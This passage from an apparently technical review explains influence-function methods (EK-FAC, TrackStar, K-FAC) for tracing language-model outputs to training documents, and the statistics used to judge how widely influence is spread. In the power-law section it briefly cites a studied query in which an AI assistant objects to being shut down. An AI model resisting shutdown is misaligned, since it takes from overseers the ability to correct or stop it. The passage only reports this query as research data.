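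Ruis and colleagues used a sample of 100,000 documents to estimate about 70 billion numbers for their 7-billion-parameter model and about 320 billion for the larger one. The document gradients were more demanding. Computing them for a whole pretraining set takes as much compute as pretraining, and each gradient is so large that loading it from disk takes longer than recomputing it.

Grosse and colleagues tried two ways of reducing this computation. The first used word overlap to pick the 10,000 most promising training sequences for each query and computed gradients only for those. This is faster but misses documents that are related to a query without sharing its words. The second compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then scored all the queries in one pass through a random sample of training text. In most of their experiments, they scanned at least 10 million sequences.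 Ruis and colleagues took the second approach with their 5 million documents and about 80 queries per model, using a faster compression method and a coarser version of EK-FAC. On a model with 124 million parameters, their scores had a correlation of 0.93 with scores calculated without these shortcuts.

Both studies measured influence only through the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token position separately. They treated the attention layers, which move information between positions, as fixed. The MLP layers hold most of the parameters, and earlier work had located factual knowledge there. But other research has found that some forms of reasoning take place in the attention layers, so leaving them out may matter more for reasoning questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues leave this for future work.

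Neither study traced the influence of fine-tuning data. Many of the completions that Grosse and colleagues examined came from a fine-tuned assistant, but they computed influence for smaller models that had only been pretrained. Their results therefore bear on how a model learns to produce such a response in pretraining, not on why the assistant gave it. Ruis and colleagues took the completions and query gradients from fine-tuned models, but the document gradients and curvature from the same models before fine-tuning. In effect, they assumed that fine-tuning needs no curvature correction of its own.

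### TrackStar

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched the entire training set of a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each document's gradient once and stores it, so later queries need no further pass through the training text. It treats every document and every query in the same way:

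1. Compute the gradient of the loss for all parameters except the token embeddings, the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. For a query, only the tokens of the completion count.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size, using running averages that the training algorithm has already kept. This stops a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating.
3. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
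4. Multiply by R^(−½), a correction for curvature and for components that all the queries share.
5. Divide by the length of the list, so that every list has length 1.

The score is the dot product of the document's list and the query's list.

Random projection multiplies a gradient by matrices of random numbers, so each number in the result is a random mixture of many of the gradient's entries. Dot products between gradients stay roughly the same because the random errors tend to cancel out. Since a single random matrix for the whole gradient would be enormous, TrackStar divides the gradient into 16 blocks and multiplies each block W by a small random matrix on either side, P₀WP₁ᵀ. Each block becomes a 64 by 64 grid, which reduces the whole gradient to 65,536 numbers.

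In step 4, R takes the place of the Hessian. It records how strongly the compressed components vary, alone and together, and the correction shrinks those that tend to be large. Chang and colleagues combined two versions:

R = λ × R_eval + (1 − λ) × R_train

R_train comes from the training documents and R_eval from the queries, which were facts in fixed wording, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". With R_train alone, documents that merely resembled the wording kept appearing among the top results. R_eval shrinks the components that the queries share, so that what is specific to each fact counts for more. The mixing weight λ (unrelated to the damping constant) was set to 0.90 or 0.99, depending on the corpus, so that the correction shrank about 1,000 of the 65,536 components.

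Step 5, unit normalisation, helps keep long, irrelevant documents from ranking highly for many queries, since these documents tend to have large gradients. The score becomes a cosine similarity between −1 and 1, which reflects whether the document and query gradients point in the same direction, regardless of the size of the document's gradient. Because the score no longer estimates a change in nats, normalisation distorts any measure of how widely influence is spread.

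| | EK-FAC, as used by Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues | TrackStar, as used by Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 52 billion and 35 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| Text searched | Samples of at least 10 million and of 5 million documents | All 365 million training passages |
| Parameters left out | Attention layers and embeddings | Embeddings |
| Main cost | A new pass through the text for each batch of queries | One pass, then 87 terabytes of storage |
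| Unit of the score | Change in log-probability | Cosine similarity |

TrackStar's compression loses information. Results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving when Chang and colleagues ran out of room to store more numbers per document. The method also uses only the model's final parameters. The researchers suspect that by the end of training, the gradients contain little information about very common facts, which a model learns early.

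### Tests against the response function and by removing documents

Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with the response function, which they computed by direct optimisation. They tested several small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters, for which they used five queries and 500 random training documents. In every case, EK-FAC correlated with the response function about as well as LiSSA did and used a fraction of the computation. It also correlated better than a plain dot product of gradients, whose highest-ranked documents had no noticeable relationship to the query.

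The comparison shows that the approximations introduce little error into the quantity they estimate, but not that this quantity matches the effect of retraining. The 500 documents were a random sample, so the correlation may not reflect the method's accuracy for the few documents ranked highest among millions. Highly ranked sequences often seemed irrelevant to the query when nearly all of their influence came from a handful of tokens. Grosse and colleagues left such sequences out of most of the examples they discuss, and they don't know whether these cases are errors or real influence.

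Ruis and colleagues tested the estimates by retraining, though only with fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a model, ranked the fine-tuning documents by their influence on 50 test items, and then fine-tuned the original model five more times without the highest-ranked documents. For comparison, they removed the same number of documents chosen at random or by how similar their gradients were to those of the test items. The table gives the results for the largest number of documents they removed. Perplexity measures prediction error, so higher is worse.

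| Fine-tuning data and measure | Documents removed | At random | By gradient similarity | By EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, perplexity | 300 of 4,656 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP), accuracy | 2,000 of 8,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Multiple-choice reading questions (RACE), accuracy | 2,500 of 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The documents that EK-FAC selected clearly mattered more than random ones. The test also supports using influence on log-probability as a guide to accuracy. The formula can't handle accuracy directly because accuracy changes in jumps. EK-FAC's advantage over gradient similarity is less certain. On DROP it was two or three questions out of 50, and when the researchers removed 1,000 documents, gradient similarity did slightly better (0.49 against 0.50). They removed up to a quarter of the fine-tuning data at once, whereas the formula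 describes the effect of one document. Nobody has run the same test on the pretraining data of a model this size, where a single document matters far less.

Chang and colleagues used a test that needs less computation. They trained the finished 8-billion-parameter model for one more step on a single highly ranked document and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The top ten documents from TrackStar raised it by an average of 2.11 percentage points each. Documents found by BM25, a standard search method that matches words and gives rare words more weight, raised it by only 0.83 points, even though they stated the fact more often. Removing the correction in step 4 lowered TrackStar's figure to 1.95, and removing unit normalisation as well lowered it to 0.04, so normalisation accounts for most of the improvement. But the test measures the effect of a small update to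 a finished model, which is very close to what TrackStar estimates. It can't show that the model would have failed to learn the fact if those documents had been missing from the start.

### Searching for text that the model needed

A harder test is to remove all the text of a certain kind, confirm by retraining that the model needed it, and then check whether influence scores can identify it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues did this for pretraining in *Under the Influence* (2026). They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and tested GradSim, which compares compressed gradients without correcting for curvature, along with TrackStar and K-FAC. They slightly adapted the last two so that all three methods used the same compression and unit normalisation.

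They chose four grammatical properties that seemed likely to depend on specific sentences:

- reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself";
- negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that need a negative or similar context, as in "I'm not playing anymore" against "I'm playing anymore";
- quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" against "There are all cars";
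- question phrases that must stay together, as in "Which girls ran?" against "Which ran girls?".

For each property, researchers removed the sentences that contained it from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and trained a second model on the rest. A model passed an item if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one.

To test facts, the researchers used 7,731 relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. A fact counted as known only if the model ranked the right answer first in all three wordings of the question, from an average of about 32 candidates. They kept the facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences. For each fact the full model passed this test on, they removed every sentence that mentioned both entities. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of them, unless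 that entity had 30,000 or more mentions. This removed 0.6 per cent of the sentences in Common Corpus and, when repeated for a model trained on Wikipedia, 1.2 per cent of the sentences there.

The table below shows how the removal affected the largest models. The last two columns give the number of items on which the two models differed.

| Property removed | Items | Accuracy with all text (%) | Accuracy after removal (%) | Only the full model right | Only the filtered model right |
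|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 1,000 | 75.0 | 49.9 | 354 | 103 |
| Negative polarity items | 100 | 86.0 | 54.0 | 33 | 1 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 1,000 | 98.1 | 91.3 | 69 | 1 |
| Question phrases | 1,000 | 58.7 | 44.5 | 191 | 49 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 601 | 18.8 | 15.1 | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5 | 17.3 | 261 | 158 |

Removing the text lowered scores on three of the grammatical properties to about chance (50 per cent) or below. The drop was small for facts, where guessing would score almost nothing, and the filtered Wikipedia model still got right 398 of the 659 facts that the full model got right.

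Sindlinger and colleagues then took the items that only the full model got right, since the removed text presumably made the difference. For each item, they ranked a sample of about 5 million training sentences by influence contrast, which is a sentence's influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one. The next table gives the share of the top ten sentences that contained the property.

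| Property | Items tested | GradSim (%) | TrackStar (%) | K-FAC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Question phrases | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC did best on all four properties. The paper describes GradSim as consistently the weakest, but TrackStar did much worse than GradSim on question phrases. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. At most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences for the Common Corpus model mentioned both entities, compared with at most 26 per cent for the Wikipedia model. Those shares are low, but random sentences would almost never mention both entities.

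BM25 found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time and matched the best influence method on question phrases, but it did worse in the other cases. The researchers had identified the reflexive sentences by searching for the pronouns, so a word search like BM25 could find them without any information about what the model learned from them.

Many of the sentences that lacked the property were still relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", K-FAC might give a high rank to a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee", which also links a pronoun to an earlier noun. For the Wikipedia facts, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19 per cent mentioned both. About 22 per cent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to unit normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.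 Other sentences stated the same relation but with a different answer, such as one naming the capital of Germany.

A sentence can be influential without having the property. When Dai and colleagues removed influential sentences that lacked a construction and retrained their models, accuracy on that construction fell. The percentages in the table measure how often the text selected by the method contains the property, so they understate how often that text matters. The filters also make errors. In a manual check, only 62 per cent of the sentences picked out by the filter for question phrases had the construction, and the filter missed 38 per cent of the sentences that did.

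Other results are less favourable to the methods. For reflexive pronouns and question phrases, K-FAC found sentences with the property only slightly more often for items that depended on the removed text than for others. Its scores may partly reflect resemblance between texts, regardless of what the model learned from them. When K-FAC did find a sentence with a reflexive pronoun, the pronoun matched the one in the query in 96 per cent of cases. For reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked much less well than ranking by the contrast between the correct and incorrect sentences. That contrast requires a matching wrong answer, which most studies of ordinary completions don't have.

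The experiment doesn't test the large-scale studies directly, because its models had at most 356 million parameters and its documents were single sentences. The correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC made almost no difference, but the query compression that Grosse and Ruis used had a larger effect. In a small test with 16 queries per property, rankings from compressed queries had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with rankings from the other versions of K-FAC. Even so, the share of top-ten sentences with the property was within 6 percentage points of the best version's. The implementation may therefore affect which documents rank highest, even when it doesn't affect what kind of documents they are.

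### Objections to the estimates

Sindlinger and colleagues, citing Mlodozeniec and colleagues, give variation between training runs as one reason to doubt that even an exact calculation of the effect of removing a document would be a good target. The response function partly addresses this concern because it describes one finished model, but that doesn't help someone deciding what to include in the next training set.

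The removal tests by Ruis and colleagues provide some reassurance. Rankings from one fine-tuned model predicted which documents would matter, on average, in five new runs. But those runs all started from the same pretrained model, so they differed less than runs from scratch would. Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one pair of models for each comparison, and the two models in each pair received their text in different orders. The 158 Wikipedia facts that only the filtered model knew suggest that chance affected the results. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these facts to competition between answers. For example, with "Warsaw" gone, the model can choose "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. If some of the 158 arose by chance instead, then so did some of the 261 facts that only the unfiltered model knew, and no method could have traced those to the removed text.

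Another objection is that these estimates explain a completion's log-probability, or equivalently its loss, which depends on topic, wording and format as well as on the trait a researcher cares about. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Matthew Kowal and others found in *Concept Influence* (2026) that loss-based scores bring up documents tied to generic concepts in the query, and that measuring influence on the model's internal representation of the trait recovered the relevant documents more directly. The influence contrast is one remedy, since it subtracts whatever the right and wrong answers share. TrackStar's correction for shared components does something similar for queries with a common format. Grosse and Ruis used neither, so some of the documents they found may be influential because of how a completion is written rather than what it states.

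Methods that work on a few hundred candidates can also fail on millions, so small tests are poor evidence of how a method will perform in a realistic search. Chang and colleagues tried an older method called TRAK, which had done well at finding the sentences that state a given fact among about 300 distractors. They measured this by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the top result always states the fact and 0.5 if the first such result is always in second place. TRAK scored 0.401 on the small test and 0.001 when searching all 19.6 million sentences. Training the model for one more step on the sentences TRAK chose slightly lowered the probability of the right answer. Chang and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the lack of unit normalisation and to a correction that TRAK applies to whole documents instead of single tokens, so the result isn't evidence against influence functions in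 general.

Some newer methods, such as SOURCE and MAGIC, follow the course of training instead of relying only on the final parameters, which could bring their estimates closer to the true effect of removing a document. Sindlinger and colleagues left these methods out of their comparison because they are hard to apply to many queries at once.

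## Measuring how widely influence is spread

A search over 5 million documents produces 5 million influence scores for each query. Researchers summarise these with a few statistics, and whether the influence looks concentrated or diffuse can depend on which statistic they use. Some of the statistics are also misleading when the training data contains near-duplicates, when the search covers only part of the data, or when researchers rescale or discard scores.

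### The main statistics

Studies of influence in language models rely mainly on six measures:

- Influence per nat is a document's influence divided by the information content of the completion.
- The share held by the top documents is the sum of the highest scores divided by the sum of all positive scores. The top documents can be a fixed number, such as ten, or a percentage of those searched.
- The power-law exponent describes how quickly documents become rarer as scores rise.
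- The top-1 influence margin, which Meeus and colleagues proposed, is the largest score divided by the second largest.
- The correlation between two queries shows whether the same documents score highly for both. It is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated.
- The presence of the answer is how often a document that states the answer appears among the top documents. Chang and colleagues looked at the top 10 for each fact, and Ruis and colleagues at the top 500 for each question.

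Only influence per nat measures how strongly a document affects a completion. The other measures describe the pattern of influence, so multiplying all the scores for a query by ten would leave its shares, exponent, margin and correlations unchanged. Influence per nat is less reliable when the model is already almost certain of a completion, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero and magnifies any noise in the score.

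Another measure is the effective number of documents, which is the square of the sum of the influence scores divided by the sum of their squares. It is 10 if ten documents have equal influence and the rest have none, and 1 if a single document has all the influence. Ecologists use the same calculation for species in a habitat, and economists use it for firms in a market.

### A worked example

The following illustration uses an invented training set of ten documents and three queries.

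- Query A asks for a fact that only one document states. That document scores 0.60 and the other nine score 0.01 each.
- Query B asks for a fact that appears in five near-duplicates. Each of them scores 0.12, and the other five documents score 0.01 each.
- Query C asks for a calculation. All ten documents apply the same method to other numbers, and they score 0.05, 0.04, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02.

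Suppose also that the completions for A and B carry 2 nats each and the longer completion for C carries 10. For query A, the scores sum to 0.69 and their squares sum to 0.3609, so the effective number is 0.69² / 0.3609, or about 1.3.

| | Query A (one source) | Query B (five near-duplicates) | Query C (a procedure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total influence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Top document's influence per nat | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
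| Top document's share | 87% | 18% | 17% |
| Top-1 influence margin | 60 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Effective number of documents | 1.3 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| Effective number after summing near-duplicates | 1.3 | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| Top document states the answer | Yes | Yes | No |

Query A is concentrated by every measure. Query B looks diffuse only because its five leading documents, which are versions of one text, are counted separately. Its top share and margin are then close to those of query C. Treating the five as a single source gives them an influence of 0.60 and lowers the effective number from 5.8 to 1.2.

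A low margin alone therefore can't distinguish near-duplicates from a procedure. It is more informative when combined with the size of the influence, because the top document has little influence in query C. Meeus and colleagues used both measures to search their photographs. They picked the six with the smallest margins among those with above-median self-influence, and each had a near-duplicate in the training set.

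Summing the scores of near-duplicates requires deciding how similar two documents must be to count as one source. Two copies of a press report clearly count as one, but two journalists' reports of the same match might not. The sum can also be too low, because removing all the near-duplicates together could harm the model much more than their separate scores suggest. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two studies that make this criticism of removing documents one at a time.

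The presence of the answer distinguishes B from C, but not A from B. Whether researchers find the answer also depends on how many documents state it and how far down the ranking they look. Its absence from the top-ranked documents means little unless it occurs elsewhere in the text they searched, so Ruis and colleagues also looked for it in the rest of their sample. Deciding whether a passage states a fact introduces further errors. Chang and colleagues used a language model to judge web passages, and in a manual check the model had a false-positive rate of 13 per cent and a false-negative rate of 11 per cent.

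### Correlation between queries

The statistics in the table describe one query at a time, so they can't show whether the documents behind query C would help with other calculations. Suppose query D asks for the same kind of calculation with different numbers, and the ten documents, in the same order as for C, score 0.04, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. The average is 0.03 for both queries. In hundredths, the differences from that average are:

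C: 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1, −1, −1

D: 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, −1, 0, −1, −1, −1

The products of the pairs add up to 8, and the squares add up to 10 for each query. The correlation is 8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.8, so documents that help with C tend to help with D. By contrast, if another query had the same pattern of scores as A but its fact was stated only in a different document, its correlation with A would be −0.11.

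A high correlation doesn't require many shared documents, though. If one document stated both facts, the two queries would have a correlation of 1 but still depend on a single source. Ruis and colleagues found a trivia page that answers two of their questions by naming both the world's highest mountain and its largest ocean.

Queries can also correlate because their completions look alike. In the same study, a question about the chemical symbol for gold and one about the larva of a housefly had a correlation of 0.63, apparently because both answers were short sentences ending in a quoted word. To estimate how much such resemblances contribute, the researchers added control questions that looked like the real ones but required no reasoning or recall. One, for example, stated the slope of a line and then asked for it. Comparing against these controls is more useful than testing for statistical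 significance, because with 5 million documents even a correlation of 0.002 would be more than four standard errors from zero.

### Searching a sample of the training data

Suppose researchers score only a random sample of five of the ten documents. Query A's total influence will be 0.64 if the sample includes its one source and 0.05 if it doesn't. Query C's total will always be between 0.11 and 0.19. Query B's total can fall to 0.05, but only if the sample misses all five near-duplicates, which has a 1 in 252 chance of happening.

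If the sample misses A's source, the five remaining documents score 0.01 each and the effective number is 5, the highest possible for five documents. A query that depends on one document then looks perfectly diffuse. The only sign of the error is the low total, which is also typical of a query like C.

Searches of large models usually cover a much smaller fraction of the training data. A 1 per cent sample has a 99 per cent chance of missing a document that occurs once, but would typically include about ten copies of a text that occurs 1,000 times. Sampling therefore favours sources that are common in the training data.

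Comparing many queries can help show whether answers depend on a few rare documents. If they do, the sample will contain the sources for some queries but not others, so influence will vary widely from query to query. Ruis and colleagues treated this variation as evidence of such dependence and found more of it among factual questions than among reasoning questions. They acknowledge that the sources for reasoning might instead be so rare that the sample missed them for every question. They consider this unlikely, partly because the top documents were clearly relevant and because the sample contained answers to many reasoning steps, but those answers did not rank highly.

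Grosse and colleagues used fitted power laws to estimate how many random training sequences they would need to scan to find ten at least as influential as the top ten from their word-overlap search. For most queries, the estimate was about 5 million, fewer than they scanned in most of their experiments. This suggests that random scans can find highly influential sequences, though the researchers expect that their scans missed some of the most influential ones.

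### Normalised scores

TrackStar scales each document's gradient to unit length, so it ignores the gradient's original size. Chang and colleagues explain that this is equivalent to looking for the documents that most change the model's loss on the query for a limited change in its overall loss. This is a sensible way to find specifically relevant documents, but it removes the information needed to measure how widely influence is spread.

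In query A, suppose that the source's gradient has length 20, after any correction for curvature, and that the gradients of the query and the other nine documents have length 1. The source's score of 0.60 is then 20 × 0.03, where 0.03 is its cosine similarity with the query, and each other document's score is 1 × 0.01. Normalisation reduces the source's score to 0.03 and leaves the others at 0.01. The source still ranks first, but its share falls from 87 to 25 per cent and the effective number rises from 1.3 to 8, although the model and its training have not changed.

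Normalisation can also change the ranking. A document with a gradient of length 10 and a similarity of 0.3 has a raw score of 3, five times that of a document with length 1 and similarity 0.6. After normalisation, the second document scores twice as high as the first. Very short texts can rank higher as a result, and Sindlinger and colleagues suspect this happened with their verbless fragments.

Raw scores have the opposite problem, since a document with a large gradient can rank highly for an unrelated query. For one question about the slope of a line, the top document for Ruis and colleagues' larger model was a page about a lunar eclipse in 1946. Ruis and colleagues used raw scores to measure the amount and spread of influence, but divided them by the length of the document's gradient before searching the top 500 documents for answers. Their findings about how widely influence is spread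 and whether the top documents contain answers therefore come from somewhat different rankings.

### Discarded negative scores

Many documents have negative influence, which makes it hard to define each document's share of the total. If three documents score 0.5, 0.5 and −0.9, the total is 0.1, and each document with a positive score supplies 500 per cent of it. Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. both avoid this by dividing by the sum of the positive scores alone.

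Discarding negative scores creates a different distortion when many scores are mostly noise. Suppose researchers add 1,000 irrelevant documents to query A, half scoring 0.01 and half −0.01. These scores sum to zero, but discarding the negative half leaves 500 positive scores that add up to 5. The share of A's source falls from 87 to 11 per cent, and the effective number rises from 1.3 to 79.

Grosse and colleagues suspect that their shares understate concentration for this reason, and they know of no good way to correct for it. Reporting the influence of the top documents in nats avoids the problem, because those scores don't depend on the rest of the ranking.

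### Power laws

Some quantities cluster around a typical value. Adult heights do, but the populations of cities don't, since the largest cities are thousands of times bigger than most towns. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, explain how to tell whether such a quantity follows a power law. Above some minimum value x_min, the probability density of a power law is

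p(x) = ((α − 1) / x_min) × (x / x_min)^(−α)

where α is the exponent. Adding up the density above a given value gives the proportion of cases that are at least that large:

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^(−(α − 1))

If α is 2.5, documents that score at least 0.1 are about 32 (10^1.5) times as common as documents that score at least 1. A lower exponent means a heavier tail, in which very high scores are less rare.

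Studies of influence plot power laws in different ways, so their exponents are easy to confuse. On logarithmic axes, each of these plots is a straight line, but the slopes differ:

| What the plot shows | Slope | Slope if α = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How common each score is | −α | −2.5 |
| How many documents reach at least a given score | −(α − 1) | −1.5 |
| The score of the document at each rank | −1/(α − 1) | −0.67 |

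Ruis and colleagues report the slope of score against rank, where a steeper slope means more concentrated influence. Their average slopes, between −0.32 and −0.38, correspond to α between about 3.6 and 4.1.

Clauset and colleagues warn against estimating α by fitting a straight line to such a plot. On 10,000 artificial values with a true exponent of 2.5, a line through a histogram gave 1.39, while maximum likelihood, which finds the exponent that makes the data most probable, gave 2.50. A line through the ranked values, which is closer to what Ruis and colleagues fitted, gave 2.49, but its calculated margin of error was far too small. A straight-looking plot is also weak evidence that the data follow a power law, so Clauset and colleagues recommend testing the fit and comparing it with other distributions.

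### A heavy tail with no dominant document

Grosse and colleagues fitted power laws to the influence scores of eight queries on their 52-billion-parameter model. They scanned just over 5 million random training sequences and used maximum likelihood to fit the top 500 scores for each query. For most queries, a power law fitted better than the six other distributions they tried. Those six did not include the log-normal, a common alternative that can also have a long tail.

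The reported power-law exponents (α) are 2.1 for a query about making paperclips, 2.28 for one in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down, and 2.57 for one about water. A power law has an infinite standard deviation when α is below 3. Any real set of scores has a finite standard deviation, but as a scan grows, rare scores keep appearing that are high enough to dominate the sum of the squares. Statistics that depend on that sum, such as the effective number, may therefore not stabilise.

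These exponents should be treated with caution because the formula that Grosse and colleagues print for the cumulative curve uses α where Clauset and colleagues have α − 1. If the reported values followed the printed formula, all three standard deviations would be finite. The statements by Grosse and colleagues about infinite values are correct under the convention of Clauset and colleagues, so they probably used that convention.

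The other reason is that the power law fits some queries' scores poorly. Grosse and colleagues generated artificial data from each fitted power law and counted how often it matched the curve less well than the real scores did. Clauset and colleagues suggest rejecting the power law if this happens in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. Two of the eight queries clearly failed, at 1 per cent, and another was borderline, at 10 per cent. One of the two failures was the query about water, so the claim that its scores have an infinite standard deviation depends on a curve that doesn't fit them.

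In the researchers' 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of sequences held between 12 and 52 per cent of the positive influence, depending on the query. This is much more concentrated than equal influence or random noise would produce. If every sequence had equal influence, the top 1 per cent would hold 1 per cent of it. If the scores were random noise following a bell curve around zero, the top 1 per cent of sequences with positive scores would hold about 4 per cent of the positive influence, and the top 1 per cent of all sequences would hold about 7 per cent.

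But 1 per cent of 5 million sequences is still 50,000. For the eight queries on the larger model, influence scores above 0.1 were rare and none was above 1.

An invented example shows how these findings fit together. Suppose that 5 million documents all have positive influence on a completion, that the top document scores 0.1, and that scores follow a power law with α = 2.5 throughout. The document at rank r then scores 0.1 × r^(−2/3), so the one at rank 1,000 scores 0.001. Adding up the scores gives these totals:

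| Documents | Combined influence (nats) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Top 10 | 0.41 | 0.8% |
| Top 50,000 (1 per cent) | 10.8 | 21% |
| All 5 million | 51 | 100% |

The tail is heavy enough to make the standard deviation infinite, and the share of the top 1 per cent is within the range that Grosse and colleagues found. Yet the top ten documents supply less than 1 per cent of the influence. The effective number of sources is about 73,000, a small fraction of 5 million but still very large.

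Grosse and colleagues conclude that the completions they examined drew on many sequences in combination. They argue that each completion carries much more than 1 nat of information, so no single sequence with an influence below 1 could account for it. This argument is somewhat loose if information content means −ln p under the trained model, as Ruis and colleagues define it, because −ln p measures how improbable the completion still is under the model, not how much the model learned.

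A better comparison is with the increase in log-probability during training. A model choosing at random among 50,000 tokens would give each one a log-probability of about −10.8. If training raises this to −1 on average, a completion of 50 tokens gains about 490 nats. Much of that gain comes from general knowledge of the language, but the gap is wide enough to support the conclusion for long completions. The conclusion is less secure for a one-word answer, where knowing a particular fact may add only a few nats and a single document could supply much of that.

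A single high influence score isn't strong evidence that a model's output depends on that training sequence. In the 810-million-parameter model, one sequence had an influence of 1.089 on the solution to a simple word problem about selling clips, but the highest-ranked sequences for that query consisted largely of repeated, irrelevant tokens.

The many contributing sequences may also be copies of one text, as in query B. When Grosse and colleagues used the opening of the Gettysburg Address as a prompt and the next few sentences as the completion, the top sequence had an influence of 0.452 on the 52-billion-parameter model, well below 1 nat. An influence of that size would make the completion about 57 per cent more probable. All of the top 100 sequences contained nearly the same passage. Counting them separately would give 100 contributing documents, although the model learned the same speech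 from all of them.

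## Arithmetic and algebra questions compared with factual questions

The main evidence on whether models use training data differently for reasoning and recall comes from Ruis and colleagues, who ranked the same 5 million documents by their influence on answers to mathematical and factual questions. They conclude that models solve simple mathematical problems by applying procedures learned from related documents, and that these documents form a more general set than those that influence factual answers. Their results show fairly clearly that similar problems share influential documents, but the evidence that reasoning depends on a wider range of documents is weaker.

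### The questions, controls and documents

The two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, belong to Cohere's Command R series and were pretrained on the same data. Each answered 100 questions: 40 that required reasoning (two sets of 20), 40 that required recalling a fact, and 20 controls.

| Type of problem | Model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | 7 billion | (7 − 4) × 7 |
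| Slope of a line through two points | Both, with the same questions | (93, 28) and (74, 47) |
| Linear equation | 35 billion | 5x + 21 = 91 |

To choose these types, the researchers tested each model on 100 problems of each type and kept the types on which it got at least 80 right when told to think step by step. No answer required a fraction. The linear equations all had positive solutions, because the larger model reached 80 per cent only with that restriction. Sixteen of the 40 factual questions were the same for both models, and the rest of the larger model's questions were more obscure.

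A model can answer all 20 control questions by copying from the prompt. Ten of them resembled factual questions. In one, the prompt included the name (Wirtu) and height (29,029 feet) of the tallest mountain on the planet Zog, and the model had to give both. The other ten resembled reasoning questions. In one of these, the prompt included the number of children on a bus (21), and the model had to give that number.

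The researchers drew six documents at random from every pretraining batch. The sample therefore has roughly the same mix of sources as the full data and covers all of pretraining.

### Which questions shared influential documents

Ruis and colleagues correlated the document scores for each pair of questions to test whether questions that require the same procedure share influential documents. On the smaller model, pairs of slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32. Control questions that stated a slope and then asked for it had an average correlation of 0.05 with the slope questions. Pairs of factual questions averaged 0.06 on the smaller model and 0.03 on the larger.

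Unrelated questions sometimes correlate too, so the researchers also used a stricter threshold. For each question type, the threshold was the highest correlation between any question of that type and a question of another type. They then counted the pairs within the type that exceeded it. For slope questions on the larger model, the threshold was 0.30.

| Type of question | Model | Pairs above the bar | Highest correlation within the type |
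|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |
| Facts | 7 billion | 5 of 780 | 0.63 |

On the larger model, no pair of factual questions had a correlation above the threshold, and most pairs of linear equations didn't either. Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial features mainly explain the correlations for linear equations, and they connect this with the larger model's less reliable performance on them. The evidence for shared procedures therefore comes from slope questions and, to a lesser extent, arithmetic.

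### Influence per nat and the search for answers

Documents had less influence per nat on reasoning answers than on factual answers, no matter how far down the ranking Ruis and colleagues counted, although a few factual questions had lower totals than the reasoning questions. They infer that the models rely less on each document when they reason.

They then searched the top 500 documents for each question, using keywords and a more capable model, Command R+, and checked the results by hand. They counted a reasoning answer as found even if its steps were spread over several documents, with 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. They found answers to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. For reasoning questions, they reported 7.4 per cent for the smaller model and zero for the larger. The 7.4 per cent represents two answers, which would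 be 5 per cent of 40 questions, but the gap between factual and reasoning questions is large either way.

Some factual answers appeared in several documents. For the question about Everest's height, the documents ranked 1, 4, 6 and 7 contained the answer. A Portuguese news report about a 19-year-old climber also gave the height. The researchers came across answers in languages other than English eight times for the smaller model and four times for the larger.

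The researchers also looked for answers to the reasoning questions in a random subset of the full sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in documents that ranked outside the top 500. For one question, they found a complete answer split between two documents, at ranks 896,542 and 4,997,351. The arithmetic answers were therefore in the sample but mostly didn't rank highly.

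Across all the slope and linear-equation questions, the same search found answers to only three steps. The lack of answers near the top of the rankings is therefore weak evidence about how the model uses documents that contain them. The full training data also probably included few of the exact slope questions, because each question involves four numbers, and four numbers below 100 can be combined in about 100 million ways.

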